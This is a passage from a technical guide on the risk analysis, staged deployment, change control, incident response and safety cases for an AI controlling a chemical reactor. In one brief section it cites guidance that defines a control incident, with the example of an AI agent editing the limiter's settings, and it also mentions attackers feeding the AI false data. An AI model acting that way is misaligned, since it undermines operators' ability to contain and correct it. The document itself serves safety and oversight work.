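A third dependence comes from the trip's time budget. After a large overfeed, such as 170 litres an hour, neither the trip nor the operator is quick enough, so only the limiter and the relief valve count. If 1 in 20 of the AI's excursions would be of this kind, that is 0.1 a year, and the accident frequency is

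0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000 a year.

This one sequence is ten times over the target and far exceeds everything in the table, which rests on the unstated assumption that the trip could handle every excursion. The best remedy is a plate in the feed line with a hole small enough to pass at most 130 litres an hour. This would keep the peak temperature at 198 °C, just below the point of damage, whatever the limiter did, but filling the vessel between batches would take longer.

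### How much credit the control system can get

IEC 61511 limits what a plant may claim for its ordinary control system, the equipment that runs the process and doesn't have to meet the safety standard. Ed Marszal, who heads Kenexis and sits on the American committee for the standard, explains three of the limits. Engineers may not assume that the control system starts an accident sequence less often than once in 100,000 hours, or roughly 0.1 times a year. They may claim that a protection layer in the control system reduces the frequency by a factor of 10 at most. Only one such layer counts if the control system started the sequence, but two may count if something else did, for a total factor of 100, as Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* also reports.

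The first limit annoys engineers, and Marszal concedes that it is pessimistic, since it implies ten dangerous failures a year in a small plant with 100 control loops. He defends it partly because people can change an ordinary control loop without the review that a safety system gets. Even with an excellent AI, the reactor's owner could not claim fewer than 0.1 excursions a year unless the owner designed, documented and tested the AI as a SIL 1 controller. Otherwise, replacing the old controller with an AI could raise the calculated excursion rate a lot but hardly lower it.

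The third limit has a larger effect. The AI writes setpoints, so it is safest to treat it as part of the control system. The limiter runs on an ordinary controller, and the alarm appears on the operators' screens. Both are therefore control-system layers in a sequence that the control system started, so only one of them counts. The frequency is again 2 in 100,000. The backup controller that takes over at 171 °C adds no further credit, for the same reason. Nor does a standby processor, because it shares firmware and other parts with the main one and takes over only if something detects the fault.

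The owner can rebuild the limiter as a SIL 1 safety function, or take the alarm out of the control system by wiring a horn and a lamp to their own thermometer. The second option would probably be cheaper, and would also solve the problem of the processed reading.

According to Kenexis, the standard also adds requirements when instruments are together credited with reducing risk by a factor of 10,000 or more. The alarm, limiter and trip reach exactly that threshold (10 × 10 × 100). The relief valve doesn't count toward it because it is mechanical.

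### When the trip acts too often

Multiplying demands by a probability of failure works only when demands are rare. HSE restricts the usual equations to functions that face at most one demand a year and at most two demands for every test. Even without a limiter, the trip faces 0.2 demands a year from the AI if the alarm works. Without the alarm as well, it faces 2 a year, which exceeds HSE's yearly limit.

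King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, gives a formula for a single-channel function that also covers frequent demands:

*H* = λ(1 − e^(−*DT*/2))

*H* is the number of demands a year that occur while the function is broken, λ is the function's number of dangerous failures a year, *D* is the total number of demands a year, and *T* is the time between tests in years. If the reactor's trip might fail dangerously once in 50 years (λ = 0.02) and is tested yearly, the usual estimate of the chance that it is broken when needed is 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01.

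| Demands a year | Unmet demands a year, simple multiplication | Unmet demands a year, King's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.0019 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

In the last row, simple multiplication gives one failure to act every 5 years, although the trip breaks only once every 50 years. This overestimates the risk, which is safe but can lead a plant to buy more protection than it needs. King describes a gas installation with about 22 demands a year where the wrong method gave a requirement of SIL 2 and the right one gave SIL 1.

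Frequent demands on a safety function can also require extra hardware. Under IEC 61511, a SIL 2 function that acts more than once a year must still work after one device has failed, which the standard doesn't require at lower demand, according to Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*. An AI that kept setting off a SIL 2 trip could therefore oblige the owner to fit a second shut-off valve. Testing more often is a poor alternative. In an example by Lundteigen and colleagues, a function with 20 demands a year would need about 36 tests a year, enough to wear out the equipment.

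King's formula also assumes that the trip fails only by breaking down. A trip that is too slow for a large overfeed fails on every such demand, even when its parts are new, so λ is not an upper limit on the rate of those accidents.

### What a clean test record can prove

Some of these probabilities come from decades of service records. For a new AI or a new limiter there are none, and the owner has to rely on tests. If a device fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record is the 95 per cent upper bound:

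(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The same reasoning works for hours of operation.

| Claim | Evidence needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Limiter fails at most 1 time in 10 | About 30 trials |
| Trip fails at most 1 time in 100 | About 300 trials |
| Trip fails at most 1 time in 1,000 | About 3,000 trials |
| AI causes at most 2 excursions a year | 18 months |
| Controller fails dangerously at most once in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours, or 34 years |

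One failure during the 34 years would raise the requirement to about 54 years. Ten plants running the same model could accumulate the hours in a tenth of the time, provided their conditions resembled those of the plant the claim is about.

The trials must also be independent. A technician who requests 150 litres an hour 30 times in one afternoon has run something closer to one trial than to 30. The technician should make the requests at different temperatures, after restarts, with a sensor disconnected and while the controller is busy.

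Testing can support modest claims well. If the AI causes exactly two excursions in its first year, the true rate could still be as high as 6.3 a year, at the same confidence level. At that rate, with the limiter, a working alarm and the plate in the feed line, the accident frequency would be 6.3 in 1,000,000, which meets the target if the other causes are small. Without the limiter it would be 6.3 in 100,000, which misses the target. With all three safeguards in place, the owner only needs to know that the AI causes fewer than about ten excursions a year.

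Updating the model weakens this evidence. If engineers retrain it every four months and count only the current version's record, they never have more than four months without an excursion, and the upper bound never drops below 9 excursions a year. The reactor would barely meet its risk target, with almost no allowance left for other causes. Discarding all the old evidence may be too strict, since a small update probably leaves most behaviour unchanged. But retraining can unintentionally change other behaviour, and replaying old excursions to the new version only tests it on the ones already known.

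Drift in the plant weakens the evidence too, because 3/*n* applies only to conditions like those in the test.

### Can an AI layer earn a number?

So far we have considered the AI only as a cause of accidents. An owner might also install a second AI to watch for runaway reactions and close the feed early, then ask to count it as a layer of protection that fails 1 time in 10.

Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, opposes this kind of design. Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, accepts that AI may optimise and advise, but writes that "independent protection layers must remain outside the AI reasoning layer". Protection layers exist for when the system running the plant is wrong, and Koelemij considers opaque or adaptive behaviour in them extremely difficult to justify. An attacker could also feed the AI false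 data so that it acted wrongly while appearing normal, and a failure rate measured in trials without such an attack would not account for this. HSE (2016) doubts LOPA more generally, and considers it poorly suited to complex systems because their failures can depend on each other, while LOPA's central assumption is that failures are independent.

The best argument for giving the model credit is that operators get credit even though nobody can formally verify them either. Operators get tired, change with experience and can't always explain what they did, yet their response to an alarm is assigned a 0.1 probability of failure. IEC 61511 gives the same credit to ordinary control equipment that wasn't built to the safety standard. A frozen model with its own sensors, no other task and no power except to close the feed could be more reliable than either, and 30 trials without a failure would support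 a claim of 0.1. A plant also may not pay for a protective layer that gets no credit in its risk analysis.

The comparison is partly fair, but an operator's mistakes have little to do with the controlling AI's, whereas a second model trained on the same plant records may miss exactly the excursions that the first one causes. The 30 trials would have to use those excursions. At two a year, the real plant would take 15 years to supply them, so most would have to come from a simulator. If a narrow, frozen model passed such trials, 0.1 seems defensible, but not 0.01, which would need 300 trials. Until a standard covers this case, it is prudent to install the second AI if it helps but enter it in the calculation as 1, since the reactor can meet its target without it.

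### One number for a systematic fault

A deeper dispute is whether such a number means anything. Valves wear out more or less at random, so a failure rate describes them well. A flaw in software or in a trained model is *systematic*, meaning it is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. HSE's guidance addresses random failures with reliable hardware, backup devices and testing, and systematic failures with well-managed design, operation and modification. On this view, a figure of 0.1 for a neural network is a guess presented as a measurement.

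Defenders of assigning the model a failure probability reply that even if the flaw is always present, the conditions that trigger it arise at random, so the failures do too. They can also point out that LOPA already includes human error. Leaving the model out of the calculation doesn't make it safe, and in effect assigns it a failure probability of either 0 or 1.

Both sides have a point. Suppose the second AI works perfectly except when the cooling water is above 24 °C, when it misses every runaway. That happens on 36 days a year, so over the whole year it appears to fail 1 time in 10. But warm water also causes many of the excursions. If half of them occur on those 36 days, the layer fails 1 time in 2. The layer does have a probability of failure, but it depends on the demands as well as the model, and testing on randomly chosen days would underestimate it by a factor of five. Giving a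 separate figure for each known condition is less misleading than giving one average, but it still leaves out the conditions nobody has thought of. Foord and colleagues similarly concede that risk calculations in general, however well analysts do them, give no absolute indication of the residual risk.

### As low as reasonably practicable

An owner who meets the target may still have to do more, because many countries require owners to reduce risk until it is *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), which means adding measures until the cost becomes disproportionate to the gain in safety. Chambers recommends choosing a LOPA target that already satisfies this test, as British law expects. SLAC's *Hazard Control Selection and Management Requirements* (2024), the rules of an American accelerator laboratory, set acceptable risk as the minimum and ALARP as the goal beyond it.

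Suppose the owner values a burst vessel, including the harm to people, at €50 million. Giving the alarm its own thermometer cuts the frequency of a burst from 2 in 100,000 to 2 in 1,000,000 a year. This reduction is worth €900 a year, or €18,000 over 20 years, and the thermometer costs €3,000. A second independent limiter would cut the remaining frequency tenfold, but that is worth only €1,800 over 20 years, so a price of €15,000 looks disproportionate. If the AI caused 20 excursions a year instead of 2, however, the second limiter would be worth €18,000, which is more than its price. Because the inputs are so uncertain, engineers should check whether a pessimistic estimate would change the decision before they reject a measure.

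Someone then has to accept the remaining risk. At SLAC, people outside the responsible department review each control that the laboratory formally relies on to protect against serious harm. The control's owner accepts it, line management has to agree, and some controls also need a safety officer's approval. Later changes need approval too. For the reactor, the manager who answers for the plant's safety and can shut it down should sign. The AI's developers can supply evidence but shouldn't accept the risk on behalf of people who work near the vessel. The manager should sign for the assumptions as well as the result: at most two excursions a year, a limiter that works 9 times in 10, a separate thermometer for the alarm and a plate in the feed line. If the plant has five excursions by June, the manager's acceptance doesn't cover the higher risk.

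## Introducing, changing and withdrawing the AI

The manager who accepts the reactor's remaining risk relies on the AI causing at most two dangerous excursions a year. A new AI has no track record to support that figure, so the plant has to build one while the AI's mistakes can still do little harm. Engineers usually do this by giving the AI more authority in stages.

### Six stages of authority

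CISA and its partners recommend testing an AI first on dedicated test equipment, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then in production. The table extends this sequence to full control of the reactor, and all its criteria are invented.

| Stage | Evidence needed to advance | Event that sends the AI back |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: the AI controls a simulated vessel | 1,000 simulated days, covering every scenario from the STPA, without reaching 180 °C | The real vessel heats up faster than the simulated one |
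| Hardware in the loop: the real flow controller, limiter and backup act on a simulated vessel | The limiter blocks 30 bad requests out of 30, and the backup always takes effect within 1.5 minutes | A bad request gets through, or a takeover is late |
| Shadow running: the AI reads live data, but its requests go only to a log | Three months, including hot weather, without a request above the jacket's capacity | One such request |
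| Advice: operators enter the rates they accept | Six months with a reason recorded for every rejection, and operators catch 9 of 10 bad recommendations planted on a simulator | Accepted advice leads to a backup takeover |
| Narrow control: the AI sets the feed between 97 and 103 litres an hour, on the day shift only | Six months with at most three backup takeovers, no dangerous excursion, no demand on the trip and an explanation for every operator override | A demand on the trip, or two takeovers in a day |
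| Wider control: up to 110 litres an hour at all hours, and later the owner's other reactors | To stay at this stage, at most two excursions a year | A third excursion in a year, a demand on the trip or a failed shutdown drill |

After such an event, the conventional controller runs the reactor and the AI returns to whichever stage could have revealed the fault. After a late takeover, for example, the AI goes back to hardware-in-the-loop testing, even if it had already reached wider control.

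Shadow running shows whether the AI can handle real sensor data, but it can't show whether the AI's own decisions would gradually lead to trouble. If the AI requests 108 litres an hour while the old controller holds 100, nobody sees what the vessel would have done at 108, and the AI's next request responds to a vessel that the old controller is keeping steady. Simulation can show the effects of the AI's decisions, but only as well as the simulator matches the plant. The National Academies committee notes that neural-network controllers trained by reinforcement learning can behave unstably, which is a good reason to begin direct control within a narrow range.

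After six months without an excursion, the plant can be 95 per cent confident that the AI causes no more than about six a year. This is good enough to continue, since the reactor can tolerate up to about ten a year with all its safeguards in place, but confirming the figure of two a year takes 18 months without an excursion. Data collected between 97 and 103 litres an hour is also weak evidence about operation at 110, so the plant should raise the maximum a few litres at a time.

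The criterion for overrides requires explanations but doesn't set a maximum number of overrides. If the AI could advance only when overrides were rare, supervisors eager to finish the project might discourage operators from overriding it.

### Yokkaichi and Fadhili

The AI at the Yokkaichi chemical plant went through similar stages. Yokogawa says the project began in August 2020, about 17 months before the AI's 35-day run in direct control. Control Global reports that engineers sent the model back for more training if they found its behaviour hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear. The 35-day run needed no manual takeover, and everything produced met the quality specification. By the same arithmetic as above, 35 days without a takeover could still be consistent with about 31 takeovers a year, so the four years of routine use since then are much better evidence.

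More recently, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia has used several AI agents to control the unit that removes acidic gases from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025), which supplied the agents, describes how they took over more of the unit in each of three phases, until they controlled its core process. The agents trained on a simulator and then worked through the existing control system, which kept the plant's safety functions available. In early results, the unit used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the gases) and needed far fewer manual interventions.

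The evaluation was still under way when the announcement was published, and the announcement does not include the criteria for moving between phases or the number of times a safety function acted. The Fadhili example shows that a large plant can introduce AI control step by step, but it is little help in choosing the thresholds. Fewer manual interventions could mean that the process became steadier or that operators were watching it less closely.

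### Which changes reopen the hazard analysis

*Management of change* is the procedure for reviewing a modification before it goes into service. It matters more for a learned model than for most equipment because the evidence that the model works applies only to particular conditions, and a change elsewhere in the plant can invalidate that evidence even if the AI stays the same.

A change needs a full hazard analysis if it affects what the AI can command, what it can observe, how the process responds or what protects against the AI's errors. For other changes, it is usually enough to run *regression tests*, which repeat earlier tests to check that nothing has broken.

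| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained model with the same inputs, outputs and limits | Regression tests in simulation and on hardware, then two weeks of shadow running |
| New model that also controls the cooling water | Hazard analysis, then all six stages |
| Replacement thermometer of the same type in the same place | Calibration and regression tests |
| Thermometer of a different type or in a different place | Hazard analysis, and a new calculation of the 171 °C threshold |
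| New batch of ingredient within the tested specification | Routine laboratory check |
| Ingredient from a new supplier | Laboratory test of how fast it reacts, and a hazard analysis if the result differs |
| Supplier's update to the flow controller | Hardware tests, and a hazard analysis if timing, limits or the fallback changed |
| Any change to the limiter, backup, alarm or trip | Hazard analysis and tests of the changed part |

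The first row's apparent leniency is reasonable, even for a component as unpredictable as a retrained network, because the hazard analysis already assumes that the AI may send the worst command the limits allow. A new version can't do worse than that. Without the limits, every retraining would require revisiting the hazard analysis. But most of the previous version's record of excursions doesn't apply to the new one, so the risk calculation needs fresh evidence even when the hazard analysis is still valid.

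The ingredient rows reflect the explosion at Moerdijk, where everyone relied on old tests of a catalyst whose composition had since changed. Purchasing staff may see a new supplier's product as an exact replacement, so they need to know which purchases require an engineer's approval.

Small changes also add up. If each update is allowed to cause up to 5 per cent more takeovers in simulation than the previous version, ten updates can increase takeovers by 63 per cent. Engineers should therefore compare each version with the last one that went through all six stages. The plant can agree on the permitted changes and tests in advance, much as the FDA's change control plans set them out for medical devices.

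Moving a model to another computer can affect how well it works, even if the model is otherwise unchanged. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a road-sign detector that developers compress to run on a car's small processor. Compression stores the model's numbers less precisely and may make it less accurate, so the developers have to repeat the verification tests on the car's own hardware. The paper recommends keeping a log of deployment assumptions, such as the type of sensor, the software library and the expected range of inputs. A technician who wants to replace the reactor's thermometer could check this log to see whether the model depends on it.

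### Rolling back

If a new version performs badly, the plant needs to return to the old one quickly. Staff at Yokkaichi told Yokogawa that they could go straight back to the current model if the one they were building didn't work. To do the same, the reactor's engineers have to save the model together with its software library, sensor calibration and limit settings, because nobody has tested the old model with new settings.

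A rollback should begin by switching control to the conventional controller. Once the vessel is steady, engineers can load the earlier version, check its requests against live data for an hour and then give it control. They should practise this on the hardware test system before each update, since a missing file is much easier to deal with there.

Sometimes no earlier version of the model is suitable. If a new ingredient reacts faster than the old one, going back from version 8 to version 7 doesn't help, because every older version was trained on the slower reaction. The plant then has to stay on conventional control, probably at a lower feed rate, until engineers have measured the new reaction.

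### Responding to an AI failure

Suppose the reactor's cooling pump slows and the AI keeps the feed at 108 litres an hour. The backup takes over at 171 °C as intended, but a recent update to the control system has lengthened its delay from 1.5 minutes to 4. The vessel reaches 180 °C, and the trip closes the feed.

Operators first disconnect the AI by blocking its write channel at the gateway. They leave its server running, because switching it off could erase records in its memory. They then stabilise the process by keeping the feed closed and the cooling on, and by estimating how much ingredient is left unreacted before anyone warms the vessel again.

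Next they preserve the logs, including the AI's inputs, requests and version number, every action of the limiter and backup, and the alarms. An automatic system should copy these as soon as the trip acts, since operators will be busy and some systems overwrite old data within days.

Engineers also have to find out what else relied on the AI. The planning software may use the AI's forecast of when the batch will finish, and maintenance staff may use its estimate of the deposits to decide when to clean the jacket. CISA and its partners recommend keeping an inventory of AI components and everything that depends on them. If another of the owner's reactors is running the same version, it should go onto conventional control too.

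The plant can then restore production with the conventional controller, starting below the usual rate. Engineers have to correct the containment before they return the AI to service. With a 4-minute delay, the backup would need to take over at 166 °C instead of 171 °C, so they either lower the threshold or remove the delay, and then test the result. They should work on the AI's failure to detect the slow pump only after that, because a retrained model may make some other mistake, and a slow backup would handle it just as badly.

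US government guidance gives containment similar weight. One of the ten voluntary practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is to verify and strengthen containment before letting an AI agent resume. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that compromise the operator's controls. The reactor's plan has to cover both an AI agent editing the limiter's settings, which would be a control incident by this definition, and a badly chosen flow of 108 litres an hour, which would not.

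The guidance also covers near misses, which for the reactor would include a takeover that peaked at 179 °C. Engineers who investigate near misses have more cases to learn from than if they wait for the trip to act. The consulting firm Exponent (2026) recommends checking that a fix also deals with similar weaknesses nearby, then watching for signs that the fault is returning. For the reactor, engineers would check whether the same update had slowed the limiter.

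Responsibility for an incident may be unclear if a supplier provides the model. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces a workshop report, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. Until these are clarified, the owner needs a contract that gives the plant access to the logs and lets operators switch the AI off. CISA and its partners say suppliers should tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

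### Switching the AI off without warning

A drill shows whether the fallback works with whoever is on shift. The first few drills should be on a simulator. For a drill on the real reactor, the shift supervisor and an engineer choose a time when the vessel is steady at about 150 °C, and the engineer disconnects the AI without telling the operators. The supervisor ends the drill if the temperature passes 160 °C.

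The engineer records how long the conventional controller takes to assume control, how hot the vessel gets and which other systems stop working. After five minutes, the engineer asks an operator what is controlling the feed and at what rate, and a wrong answer counts as a failure even if the temperature did not change.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) mentions experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over from an automated car. It also warns that people may be unsure who has authority during a handover, or may override a system when it is behaving safely because they don't understand what it is doing. Some simulator exercises on taking control should therefore have the AI make an unusual but correct move, so that the right response is to leave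 it on. Others should freeze the AI's output at the last value, which is harder to notice than a complete shutdown.

Four successful drills in a year can't prove that the fallback is reliable, because at 95 per cent confidence they are consistent with a failure rate as high as 53 per cent. Drills are useful mainly for finding faults, such as an expired password or a screen that goes blank without the AI. A plant that finds no faults in several years should probably make its drills harder.

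### Withdrawing the AI permanently

An owner may retire the AI because the supplier ends support, or because the limits intervene so often that the AI's benefits no longer justify its cost. Withdrawal is also a change that needs review. Engineers have to replace anything that used the AI's output, update the conventional controller and give operators time to practise. They should also delete the AI's account and remove its network route, since an attacker could use the idle account to change the feed.

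The limiter should stay because it also blocks typing errors, and the logs should be kept in case a fault in the vessel turns out to date from when the AI was in control.

### A safety case for the reactor

A *safety case* is a structured argument, based on this evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. It consists of a claim, the reasons for believing it and the evidence for each reason. Hawkins and colleagues split the main claim into one about operation within the conditions the system was designed for and one about what happens outside them.

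For the reactor, the main claim could be that the vessel will burst at most once in 100,000 years. The argument for this claim is that the AI's commands are limited, that something else takes over when conditions become unsuitable, and that independent layers of protection remain if this fails.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| In normal operation, the backup or trip can handle any feed rate the AI can obtain | Measured heating rate, delay and overshoot, and tests of the limiter | The measurements date from before the jacket became dirty |
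| The AI loses control before conditions become unsuitable | Tests at the temperature threshold and during startup | The estimate of unreacted ingredient is wrong |
| The plant stays safe after a handover | Shutdown drills and current settings for the old controller | Every drill took place on the day shift |
| The layers fail independently | Separation tests and inspections | The same deposits affect the trip's thermometer and the relief valve |
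| The evidence applies to the version now running | Change records and version numbers | A supplier changed something without telling the plant |

The doubt about deposits, if correct, would invalidate the case. Even if every other claim in the table is true, the reactor misses its target if just one-tenth of the failures of the trip and the relief valve have a shared cause. The case therefore needs evidence about deposits, such as photographs of the thermometer pocket and the valve inlet from each shutdown. If both show the same crust, the manager should withdraw approval until engineers have separated them.

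A known weakness of safety cases is that their writers tend to look for evidence that supports the claim, so someone independent should try to refute it. Paterson and colleagues also warn that copying an argument from another system can be dangerous if the argument doesn't fit the new system.

### AMLAS and SACE

The University of York has published two methods for building such arguments. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers a single machine learning component. SACE, whose latest version appeared in July 2026, covers the whole autonomous system.

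AMLAS has six stages: set the scope, translate the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model, justify the data, justify the training, verify the model and check it after installation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) works through the process for a car's pedestrian emergency brake and lists the 34 pieces of evidence it produces. People who did not develop the model should verify it, and their test data may deliberately contain more difficult cases than normal operation would. Each update also goes through the check after installation.

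Paterson and colleagues describe a use of AMLAS on a system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis. After deployment, it became clear that the AI could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue on its map. Nobody had identified this hazard during design, so the team reopened the hazard analysis. A test that measured only correct classifications would have counted such cases as successes.

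AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples. A controller trained by reinforcement learning has no fixed set of right answers, and each action changes the situation it faces next, so engineers have to judge whole sequences of actions. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method by replacing the datasets with plans for training, internal testing and independent verification, and by treating the simulator as a source of data that has to match the real system. Its example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach its goal on at least 60 per cent of missions, and the requirements seem to allow a collision on 1 mission in 10. This is enough to illustrate the method, but a reactor would need far stricter targets and evidence from real equipment.

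SACE is most useful for the reactor where it deals with the boundary between suitable and unsuitable conditions. Engineers have to show that the system detects the boundary when approaching it, crossing it and coming back. They also have to look for transitions that should never happen, such as a switch to autonomous operation when conditions are already unsuitable. For the reactor, they would try to switch the AI on during startup and check that the control system blocks the attempt.

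SACE covers only work done before deployment, and it assumes that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe". A plant that follows it still needs its own risk target, management of change and incident response.

### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor visiting the reactor should spend more time on recent records and live tests than on the design documents, which describe how the containment was supposed to work.

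| Evidence to demand | Sign that the containment exists only on paper |
|---|---|
| Date and result of the last period on conventional control | Nobody has used the fallback since the AI arrived |
| List of accounts and what each can change | The AI, the contractor and the limiter's technician share a password |
| Log of the limiter's actions, tests and bypasses | A "temporary" bypass has been in place for months |
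| Alarm log with the response to each alarm | Operators silence alarms within seconds and change nothing |
| Version number of the running model and of the tested one | The numbers differ, or nobody can find them |
| Date of the hazard analysis and list of changes since | A sensor or ingredient is newer than the analysis |
| Drill reports, including failures | Staff knew about every drill in advance |
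| Record of near misses | There are none, although the backup has taken over several times |
| Name of the person who can stop the AI at night | Operators have to telephone for permission |

The last row may describe a fairly common problem, since operators telephoned during the Yokkaichi trial even though they could already return to normal control. An operator beside a vessel heating up by 2 °C a minute should not have to wait for someone to answer the phone.

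If there is time for only one test, the assessor should ask an operator to switch the AI off during normal running, with the supervisor's agreement. In a few minutes, this checks the operator's authority, the account permissions, the conventional controller and the alarms. If the supervisor refuses because the plant might not cope without the AI, the AI should go back to an earlier stage until the plant can.
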